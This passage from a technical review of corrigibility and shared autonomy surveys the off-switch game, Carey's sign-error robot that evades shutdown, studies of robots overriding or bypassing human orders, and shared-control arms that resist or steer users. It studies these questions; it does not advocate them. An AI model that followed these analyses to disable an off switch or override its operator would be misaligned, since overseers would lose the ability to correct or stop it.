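Lazarski and Fisac tested their method by calculating both robots' beliefs in the block game for a range of priors and values of β, without human participants or a physical robot. They use "corrigible" more narrowly than much of the alignment literature, where the word often includes accepting shutdown. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis with an earlier version of the result, describes a corrigible robot as "responsive to correction". In the block game, this means that the user can always steer the robot to any goal on its list, whatever it believed beforehand.

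### When the user isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019) argued in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that robots are safer taking people literally. In one example, a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability that the grass is off limits to two thirds. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, becomes certain, which is much too strong a conclusion if the person was just walking somewhere.

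Milli and Dragan proved a general ranking. Let U be the pair's payoff, and suppose each robot responds as well as possible to the human it assumes. With the labels used above,

U(H2, R3) ≥ U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H0, R1) ≥ U(H0, R3)

The first inequality holds because R3 is the best response to H2. The second holds because H2 adapts to R1, so it does at least as well with R1 as H0 does. The third holds because R1 is the best response to H0. So for any task, wrongly expecting teaching is never better than failing to expect it.

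They then tested the ranking on recordings of real people. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, had recruited sixty people online to cross a grid of colored tiles. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player two points, giving eight possible sets of rules. The researchers told some participants only to score points. They told the others that another person would watch their path, play on a different grid and add to their bonus. The people who were teaching went out of their way to cross several safe colors, and some looped back and forth between them.

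Milli and Dragan gave these paths to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot, and both had to guess the rules. As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot did no better than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, and its accuracy was slightly lower. It had done better with simulated teachers, so the problem was that real people don't teach the way the model assumes.

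Variation among people explains part of the result. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain all of the result, because the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead. People must also have differed from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

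Giving the pragmatic robot a blend of the two models didn't help, although the blend predicted people's moves far better. A model that predicts behavior well can still infer goals poorly, because inference depends on how the probability of a move differs from one goal to another. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which one model assigns the observed moves four times the probability that another does, yet is worse at inferring the goals.

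### What remains of the objection

Lazarski and Fisac reply that even if the robot's model of the user is inaccurate, a pragmatic robot responds more to what the user does, which gives the user more control over the outcome. We can use their own block game to compare this claim with the ranking. The table shows how often each robot and an error-free user complete the right shape when b = 0.2 and users actually want the wide shape 20% of the time.

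| User | Shape wanted | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not teaching | Wide | 0% | 100% |
| Not teaching | Tall | 100% | 50% |
| Not teaching | Average | 80% | 60% |
| Teaching | Wide | 0% | 100% |
| Teaching | Tall | 100% | 100% |
| Teaching | Average | 80% | 100% |

The averages agree with Milli and Dragan's ranking. Users who aren't teaching do worse with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, which the pragmatic robot takes as a request for the wide one. But the literal robot gets its 80% by following its prior and building the tall shape regardless of what the user does.

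The case for the literal robot therefore depends on how far the designer can trust that prior. If the robot assumes users want the wide shape 20% of the time, but they actually want it more than a third of the time, the pragmatic robot does better on average even when nobody teaches. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is above one third, both robots respond identically in this game.

The objection is stronger when the prior is accurate. The literal robot then completes the right shape 80% of the time, and the pragmatic robot does as well only if users who want the tall shape start with the top at least 75% of the time. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, people could reach a goal by different routes, one of which distinguished it better from the other goals. People asked to show the goal took that route about 61% of the time, compared with 35% for people who only had to reach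 it. If users who wanted the tall shape started with the top 61% of the time, the pragmatic robot would complete the right shape 69% of the time.

Those participants got no feedback from a learner, but users who saw a robot build the wrong shape might soon change how they start. Practice with the literal robot wouldn't help anyone who wanted the wide shape, because no available move leads to it. This is the best argument for Lazarski and Fisac's position, but it assumes that users can discover the code. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that people recognize a movement as communication when it seems to serve no outside purpose. But a free signal also advances the task, so users may not realize that the robot treats it as a message.

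Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, so that users become better teachers. In the block game, a designer could tell users to put a block on top when they want the tall shape. But if one move is enough to identify the goal, there can be no more goals than the user has moves, so a menu might work just as well. The signal saves a step over a menu, but only if the user remembers what each move means.

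## The off-switch game and the case for obedience

A robot can be corrigible in Lazarski and Fisac's narrow sense without accepting shutdown. Soon after proposing assistance games, the same four researchers turned to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They asked when a robot that could disable its own off switch would choose to leave it working. They were concerned that a robot with almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. They quote Stuart Russell, one of the four: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

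### Act, wait or switch off

In the game, the robot is considering a single action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human and has three choices. It can act at once. It can propose the action and wait, which gives the human the chance to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | Worth if the human would allow the action | Worth if the human would press the switch |
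|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting is then worth U or 0, whichever is larger. Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as good as acting (worth U) and at least as good as switching off (worth 0). The same must hold on average over the robot's belief:

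E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 )

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive and could also be negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the human stops the action in all the bad cases. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5. The advantage of waiting shrinks from 4 to 0.5, but a robot overseen by a rational human never has a reason to disable the switch.

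This works only if the human's choice depends on U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting in the first example would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. If the robot believes the action is good with probability p, then

waiting = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

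acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

For a robot that leans toward acting, waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, no mistakes | Waiting, 10% mistakes | Robot stops waiting when e exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 0.01 |

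The threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong, so it defers only to someone who errs less often than it expects to err itself. The robot therefore defers less as it grows more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain of U waits only for a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's utilities from what the human communicates. When the human is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

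People would sometimes want a robot not to defer to an error-prone human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The size of the possible harm also matters. If a bad action did 100 units of harm instead of 10, a robot that was 95% sure its action was good would keep waiting for the human's decision until the human's error rate passed 34%.

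People also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the Boltzmann rule captures this. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derived the exact threshold for such a human when the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a higher β again means a more reliable human, the robot waits when

|μ| ≤ βσ² / 2

When β = 0.1, the human lets through an action worth −10 about 27% of the time. With σ = 10, the robot waits if it expects the action to be worth between −5 and 5. Above 5 it acts, and below −5 it switches itself off without asking. If learning halves σ, the robot waits only between −1.25 and 1.25, a quarter of the original range. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to other beliefs and other kinds of mistake by treating a fallible human as a rational one whose utility function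 varies at random.

Designers can't simply keep the robot unsure, because too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In the table, a robot that is justifiably 95% confident earns 9 by acting, but only 8.5 by waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from, because a robot with no idea what the human wants can't pick a sensible action to propose.

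### How little error it takes

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how low the threshold can be, using an example adapted from Russell. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

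40.5 − 41ε

Rob therefore stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice's answer might mislead Rob because he mishears it, she is lying, or she is deceiving herself about what she wants.

This figure assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a hotel worth 90 to her as about one worth 1. If she follows the Boltzmann rule instead, most of her mistakes concern hotels she hardly cares about, and Rob keeps asking as long as her overall error rate is below about 8%. The problem is then less severe but remains, because a more confident Rob would stop asking at a lower error rate under either model.

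Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average. Neth points out that the theorem applies to someone who hears the information and then chooses freely, whereas a robot that defers has to obey the answer. At ε = 2%, Rob would lose nothing by listening to Alice but would book the hotel whatever she said. Likewise, in the table above, if the robot is 95% sure and the human errs 10% of the time, a veto lowers the robot's confidence only to 68%, and it would still prefer to act.

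The theorem also requires an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and a real system may not meet these conditions. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome can have reason to avoid information, since it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so an AI system might reasonably doubt that it will always update correctly. One reply is that designers shouldn't build systems that depart from expected utility. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but considers the restriction a real drawback, because many people are risk-averse and may want their assistants to be too.

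A stronger reply is that Rob is right to overrule Alice when her answer is probably a mistake. Neth agrees, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people from a badly specified objective, and specifying a good prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth also does not accept that failures to defer would be too rare to matter, because misleading signals are common and a single failure could be irreversible. In an example from Russell, a robot carries out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

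### What a robot gains by disobeying

A robot that always obeys will carry out people's mistaken orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied what a robot gains by treating orders as evidence of what the human wants. At each step, the human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or takes another action that it estimates the human would prefer. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with following the order.

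If the robot's model of the human is correct, this advantage is never negative, because obeying is always one of its options. It is zero if the human always gives the best order and positive if the human sometimes errs. Less rational humans eventually gain more, but the gain takes longer because their orders are noisier evidence of what they want. As the robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best.

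The result changes when the robot's model is wrong. In the simulations, each of ten possible actions had features that the human might care about, such as speed or safety in a real task. When the robot's model left out some of the features that mattered, it obeyed less than it should have, and the advantage could become negative, which Milli and colleagues call "rebellion regret." When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to, but the advantage stayed positive.

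Suppose a robot arm carries a cup that is full on 30% of trips. The user orders the fast route when the cup is empty and a slower, smoother one when it is full. The slow route lowers the user's utility by 1 because of the delay, and a spill lowers it by 10. If the robot's model includes speed but not spilling, the robot infers that the user wants speed and orders the wrong route 30% of the time. It therefore takes the fast route on every trip. When the cup is full, this gains 1 from the time saved but loses 10 from the spill, so the robot's average advantage over plain obedience is −2.7 per trip. The feeding arm that kept returning the fork to the wrong spot had a similar gap in its list of goals.

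Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. They also found a benefit in a simpler way of learning, in which the robot chooses the preferences that make the human's orders most probable instead of combining the orders with a prior. This robot takes the same actions even if it misjudges how noisy the human is, because a different noise level rescales all the estimated preferences without changing which action is best. It also follows the human's first order whenever any preferences in its model could make that order the best choice.

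The second property gives the robot a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations, and checks whether its model can explain each order on its own. If it often can't, the robot infers that features are missing and keeps obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one without the test. When the model was complete, it lost nothing after the trial period. Milli and colleagues contrast this with assistive teleoperation, including the hindsight-optimization arm of Javdani and colleagues, which assumes that the robot should assist. They think that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

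The test can detect that the model is wrong, but it can't show how. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that behavior alone doesn't reveal both what people want and how rational they are. When a user vetoes an action that the robot considers good, the user may have made a mistake or may care about something the robot's model leaves out. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) note that real behavior is much more complex than the Boltzmann rule or the other standard models, and they work out exactly how far a person's behavior can depart from each model before the inferred reward is wrong.

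### A reward with the wrong sign

A shutdown button matters most when something else in the system has already gone wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that a robot's incentive to defer can disappear in those same cases. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and can tell the robot which action to choose.

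In one robot out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. This robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54, depending on θ. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ = 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. No game yields more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human gives orders. Letting the human order a shutdown after the robot's first move doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on.

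Carey then considers several repairs:

- **Forced compliance.** If the software always obeys a shutdown order, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This earns 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work, it will do so, and the average is negative again.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** Faulty robots then accept shutdown, but working robots shut down too, so the human gets nothing.
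- **Compensation for the reward lost by shutting down.** The robot should then be indifferent to the button. In practice the result depends on small details. If avoiding the button costs the robot a little, it accepts shutdown, but if it can gain a little by using the button's parts for something else, it avoids shutdown.

Carey accepts that the original theorems hold when the prior and the reward model contain no errors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left misspecification for later work. The test proposed by Milli and colleagues would catch some errors, but Carey describes one that it would miss. In this example, the robot's software records a better action and a worse one as the same action. During the trial period, the robot records the human ordering that action every time, so its model seems perfect. Afterwards it always performs the worse one, which means it will never shut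 down if shutting down was the better action.

Carey prefers a separate shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify. It should work even if the rest of the software is badly wrong, and the robot should have no incentive to remove it. Some recent proposals also aim to make deference independent of what the robot believes about human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result covers only an AI that is already trying to maximize a human's utility, and that nobody knows how to guarantee this. It offers a method for making an AI with any goal accept correction.

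*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the AI several utility functions in a strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at its task can outweigh keeping the off switch working. The switch counts as working only if the AI would actually shut down after waiting and receiving an "off" reply. These methods don't need a correct prior over human preferences, but engineers still have to implement the safeguards correctly. A sign error in the safeguards themselves would bring back Carey's problem.

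### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. But an operator often knows less than the robot about the situation, even if the robot knows less about what the operator wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in that case a robot may have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

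In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files on a user's computer. The user knows which operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern version. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

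If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. The user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user then knows that a request means modern code, and again refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 on average, the most they can achieve.

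If one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make every decision without any loss, as the human can in the original game. Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more, or the robot less, can reduce how often the robot defers. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, an assistant whose user sees only the first digit always waits, for an average payoff of 1. When the user sees the full number, the average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one type of code without asking.

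Better communication is an obvious remedy, and it works if the assistant can report everything it knows. In the original file example, one word is enough. If the assistant says "legacy" or "modern" and then waits, the user can run the code exactly when it is compatible, which is worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. But if the assistant knows more than it can report, a slightly larger vocabulary can leave the user with less control. Garber and colleagues built games in which adding one message makes an assistant that always waited hardly ever wait, although the payoff never falls.

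Garber and colleagues argue that a robot bypassing the human can be harmful even when this gives the human the best payoff in the model, because that payoff may not include everything people care about. A user might want the final say over what runs on their computer even if it means giving up a quarter of the possible benefit. The researchers also acknowledge that their games last one round, assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and may not resemble common situations.

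Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives asking a price and considers a human who doesn't read anything into the question. The setting adapts that of *The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies when to use limited human oversight but leaves out uncertainty about preferences. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator on the floor can't see. The grasp is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the grasp seems worth

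0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

The operator would approve the grasp if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change anything, so the robot goes ahead and the stack probably falls. The robot fails to defer because the operator would give the wrong answer, even though they are reasoning correctly from what they know.

If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator can infer from a question that the shelf is unsafe. The operator then stops the grasp, and the loss is 100 instead of 840. This works only if the robot rarely asks about safe grasps, since constant questions would carry no warning. The operator can also learn from experience, but only after an accident, because 90% of hazardous grasps end in a fallen stack or a dropped item, which never happens on a sound shelf. Tong leaves out the simple remedy of letting the robot abandon the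 grasp on its own, as the robot in the original off-switch game could.

Deference can also fail when several AI agents share one overseer. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign and can launch it or ask a manager first. Each believes its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48. Given their uncertainty and the manager's error rate, an agent on its own would ask, because asking is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. Together, both launch without asking. An agent that asks risks having the manager run only the other campaign, and if the other agent launches, asking is worth −0.18 and launching −0.10. This happens because the campaigns share a budget, so the value of running both isn't the sum of their separate values. When it is the sum, agents that would each ask alone also ask together.

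## How readily real robots give way to their operators

In the off-switch game, the human can veto the robot's action with one press. Someone who shares control of a robot arm usually objects to the arm's motion by pushing the joystick the other way. The push can work by outweighing the robot's part of the motion or changing its belief about the goal.

### Old evidence and a new goal

The hedging arm assumes that its user keeps one goal for the whole reach. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, use the tools of control engineering to study how that arm's program responds when the goal changes. They found that the belief behaves like an integrator, a component that adds up everything it receives and forgets nothing. With two goals, the quantity that adds up is the logarithm of the odds:

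L_t = L_{t−1} + log( P(u_t | x, A) / P(u_t | x, B) )

Suppose each push is four times as likely under the user's goal as under the other goal. A push toward A then adds log 4 to the robot's log-odds for A, and a push toward B subtracts log 4. After n pushes toward A, the user needs n pushes toward B to return the robot to even odds. If every update carries the same amount of evidence, someone who changes their mind two seconds into a reach has to push the other way for two seconds before the robot stops favoring the old goal.

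One remedy is to cap the belief. With a cap of 0.95, the odds against B can't exceed 19 to 1. From there, two pushes toward B reduce them to about 1.2 to 1, and a third makes B the more likely goal. Aronson and Short instead propose a decay factor that shrinks the log-belief slightly at every step, so that older evidence counts less. The table compares the cap with a decay factor of 0.9.

| Pushes toward A | Pushes toward B needed, plain Bayes | With a cap of 0.95 | With decay |
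|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 3 | 7 |

Both remedies make the robot easier to redirect by accident. With the cap, three stray pushes overturn a belief that took fifty deliberate ones to build. With decay, the robot also gradually forgets the user's goal if the user lets go of the joystick.

Some newer systems try to detect when the operator changes goals. In *GUIDER 2.0*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) describe how a program's beliefs can get "stuck" on the operator's first target. They added a neural network that detects signs of a switch in the last three seconds of motion. As evidence of a switch builds up, the program gives less weight to the goal it had favored. On test data, the network caught 96.9% of changes in where the operator was driving and 99.1% of changes in what they were reaching for, each within half a second. In 20 recorded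 episodes with a real arm, the new program settled on the right grasp earlier than the old one 65% of the time, and the average gain over all 20 was 1.73 seconds. The test used recordings, so no operator experienced the new program's assistance. Contreras and colleagues also warn that an overly sensitive detector makes the assistance swing back and forth between two goals.

A robot can still use old evidence after a person changes goals. In Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues' *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a cooking robot infers a change of goal when no recipe fits the actions it has been treating as relevant, for example when someone making a salad picks up chocolate. It then searches the person's earlier actions for a set that fits a new recipe, favoring actions that many recipes share, such as chopping vegetables, which can go into a stew as well as a salad. With up to 30 recipes, this method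 did better than three other prediction methods, including a Bayesian filter that allows for goal changes but uses only a short history of actions.

Late changes are the hardest to handle, because a deliberate correction can look the same as noise. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports tests in which a monkey steered a robot through a brain implant. In some tests, the target jumped to a new place when the robot was about halfway there. In one trial, a monkey changed its motion at the last moment, when the controller's confidence was already high, and the controller overrode the command.

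### Where the arm comes to rest

If the user lets go, the hedging arm keeps moving until the pulls toward the different goals cancel. Aronson and Short show that this resting position, or set point, lies inside the goals' convex hull, the area that a string pulled tight around all the goals would enclose.

In the cost function that Javdani and colleagues wrote, the pull toward a cup weakens once the hand is within a distance δ of it. If two cups are well apart and the likelier one has probability p, the pulls therefore cancel at a distance from that cup of

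δ(1 − p) / p

With δ at 5 centimetres, the hand stops 1.25 centimetres short of the cup when p is 0.8, and about 0.3 centimetres short when p is 0.95. When p is 0.5, the pulls cancel along the middle stretch of the line between the cups, so the hand stays wherever the user leaves it on that stretch. The user has to push steadily to hold the hand anywhere else.

In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024), the same two researchers, Aronson and Short, tested how people cope when all the robot's possible goals are wrong. Thirty passers-by steered a real robot arm over one of two cups of candy and then lowered it to grasp the cup. The program's possible goals were three empty spots in a triangle around the cups, so its "assistance" pulled the robot's hand away from the candy. At first, the user and the robot contributed equally to the motion. After four trials, the researchers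 adjusted the difficulty based on each person's results.

| Trials | Robot's share of the motion | People | Successful grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 50% | 30 | 42 of 120 (35%) |
| Next four, after 0 or 1 success | 20%, at half speed | 16 | 61 of 64 (95%) |
| Next four, after 2 successes | 50% | 9 | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Next four, after 3 or 4 successes | 80%, at 1.5 times the speed | 5 | 10 of 20 (50%) |

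Everyone grasped a cup at least once, so people can overcome an assistant that is wrong about every goal. But they failed about two-thirds of the time when they and the robot had equal shares of control. The least successful group almost always succeeded once the robot's share fell to 20%, although the lower speed must have helped too. There were no unassisted trials, so the experiment can't show how many of the failures came from the false goals.

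Several participants found places where the arm would hover over a cup by itself, and lowered it from there. This was possible partly because the cups were inside the triangle; the arm would never have come to rest over cups outside it without a push. Other participants first moved the arm around to see how it responded. A program that treats every push as a step toward a goal will draw wrong inferences from these exploratory pushes.

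### How much a push counts

Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2018), in *HARMONIC*, recorded people using the feeding arm at four fixed levels of assistance. Like BRACE, they took a weighted average of the user's and robot's commands, where γ is again the robot's share. Simply adding the commands is equivalent to γ = 0.5, except for the overall speed. Twenty-four novices each made five attempts per level to position a fork over a marshmallow, which gave 480 trials with joystick, eye-tracking and other data. The last column of the table is calculated from this average and shows what happens when the user and the robot push in exactly opposite directions at full speed.

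| γ | Assistance level | Result of opposite commands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct control | Full speed in the user's direction |
| 0.33 | Low | About a third of full speed in the user's direction |
| 0.67 | High | About a third of full speed in the robot's direction |
| 1 | Robot control | Full speed in the robot's direction |

Once γ is above one half, a user can't stop an equally strong robot by pushing against it. The user can still redirect the arm, because the robot updates its belief about the goal from the joystick input, but this takes as long as the lag described above. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes assistive shared autonomy as leaving final authority with the human. At the two higher levels of assistance, that would require a separate way to stop the arm.

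When a robot's share of control depends on its confidence about the operator's goal, it can be especially hard to detect that the operator has changed their mind. The controller in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) ranges from direct operator control when its belief is spread evenly across the possible goals to full autonomy when one goal dominates. It updates this belief from the operator's gaze and the robot's motion. Under full autonomy, the controller produces that motion, so only the operator's gaze can reveal a new goal.

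Giving the robot a large share of control can also make the user's input less informative. Before the candy experiment, Aronson and Short had 24 people play a computer game in which they steered a ball to pop bubbles. Scores were highest when the program had full control of the ball and used the key presses only to infer which bubble the player wanted. But ten players described pressing keys more or less at random in that condition, compared with one under direct control and none when control was shared equally. Key presses like these are mostly noise, so they are poor evidence of the player's goal.

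### Steering people toward another goal

All these systems try to help with whatever goal the user has chosen. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot with information about a better goal, such as when the user reaches for a bottle that is too heavy for the arm. The robot estimates the user's goal and the user's adaptability, which is the probability that the user will switch to the robot's goal after seeing the robot head for it. It then decides whether to insist on its own goal or give way to the user's.

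Suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probabilities to user adaptabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.5. If the user clearly refuses to follow once, the average falls to 0.25, and after a second refusal to 0.17. The robot earns 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the user's choice, and it loses 0.32 points on each step when it seems to be pursuing a different goal from the user.

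The extra point therefore offsets about three steps of disagreement, if we ignore the discount on later rewards. This may explain why, in the simulations, the robot sometimes took the better bottle even with users who never adapted. By the time it inferred that they were stubborn, it was already close to that bottle, and it kept going towards it.

Fifty-one people then used a real arm to clear two bottles from a table, three times each. Each person first said which bottle they wanted to start with, and the researchers made the other one the better choice. The joystick only informed the robot of the user's wishes and didn't move the arm directly. One group worked with the adaptive robot, a second with a robot that always helped with the user's goal, as a hedging arm would, and a third with a robot that always went for the better bottle.

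With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people switched to the better bottle at least once, and nine did so in the final trial. Only two of the 17 people whose robot always followed their preference changed goals. Teams with the adaptive robot scored significantly higher than teams whose robot always followed the user, and significantly lower than teams whose robot never gave way. Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, which was significantly higher than trust in the robot that never gave way (p = 0.010) and not significantly different from trust in the robot that always followed the user. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview of this research, reports a similar pattern in two other settings.

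The study's groups were too small for the lack of a significant difference to show that people trusted the adaptive robot as much as the one that followed them. The researchers had also warned both of these groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They report no such warning for the third group, whose robot ignored them most, so surprise may explain some of that group's lower trust.

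Steering the user away from a bottle that is too heavy helps them if they only wanted a clear table and didn't know about the weight, but not if they were thirsty and wanted that particular drink. The robot can't distinguish these cases because its reward function penalizes disagreeing with the user but doesn't include the user's reasons for choosing the bottle.

In the off-switch game, a veto is evidence that the action is bad. Here, a user who insists on the left bottle teaches the robot only that they are stubborn, and the robot continues to value the right bottle at 11 and the left at 10. It gives way to avoid further disagreement, without allowing for the possibility that its values are wrong. So of two people with equally good reasons for their choice, the one who gives in more easily is less likely to get what they asked for. In interviews, all but one of the people who switched gave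 reasons connected with the robot's behavior. Their answers show that the robot caused the change, but not that they agreed with it. If the robot had explained that the bottle was too heavy, they could have decided for themselves.

### Handing back control when no goal fits

A robot can also use a disagreement with its user to detect that its list of goals is incomplete. Bayes' rule alone isn't enough to detect this, because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one. If a user's movements have a likelihood of 0.001 under goal A and 0.00001 under goal B, the robot becomes 99% sure of A, even though neither goal explains the movements well.

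In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot estimate how well any of its goals explains a person's actions, a measure later work calls situational confidence. For example, a person pushes a robot arm sideways to keep it away from their body, but the robot's model includes only the arm's height above the table. The push happens to lower the arm a little, so an ordinary learner would infer that the person wants it lower. The new method calculates the smallest push that would have lowered the arm that much. If the real push was much larger, the person probably meant something else, and the robot learns little from it. In recordings of twelve people pushing a real arm, the estimated confidence was significantly higher when the robot's model included what they were correcting. The follow-up paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification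 in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), stresses that the method reduces unintended learning but doesn't reveal what the person wants.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, applied the idea to teleoperation. Their program estimates the rationality parameter β separately for each known goal. A user who moves efficiently toward a goal gets a high β for it, and one whose path makes no sense for that goal gets a low one. The robot's share of control is then

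γ = 1 − min(1, 1/β)

where β is the estimate for the likeliest goal. At β = 4 the robot has three quarters of the control, and at 1 or below it has none.

Eleven people tried this on a simulated arm. When their goal was missing from the robot's list, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with a robot that blended in help toward the nearest known goal. They did about as well as with no assistance, which is the most that handing back control can achieve. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot could help with those tasks too.

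Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the method may wrongly classify a user with extremely noisy control as doing a new task when they are pursuing a known goal. The robot would then withdraw its help from a person who needs it more than most. The method might also miss an error as small as the misplaced bite in the feeding study, because the user's motion would still fit the misplaced goal almost perfectly.

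### Feeling in control

Javdani and colleagues found that people felt less in control with more assistance, but their robot wasn't given the goal and sometimes moved in ways users disagreed with. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) used an arm that was always given the object to grasp and headed straight for it. The arm moved only while the user was pushing the joystick, so letting go stopped it. Sense of agency is the feeling that one's own actions control what happens. The researchers measured it by asking users whether the arm seemed to obey their will and whether they felt they were causing its movement.

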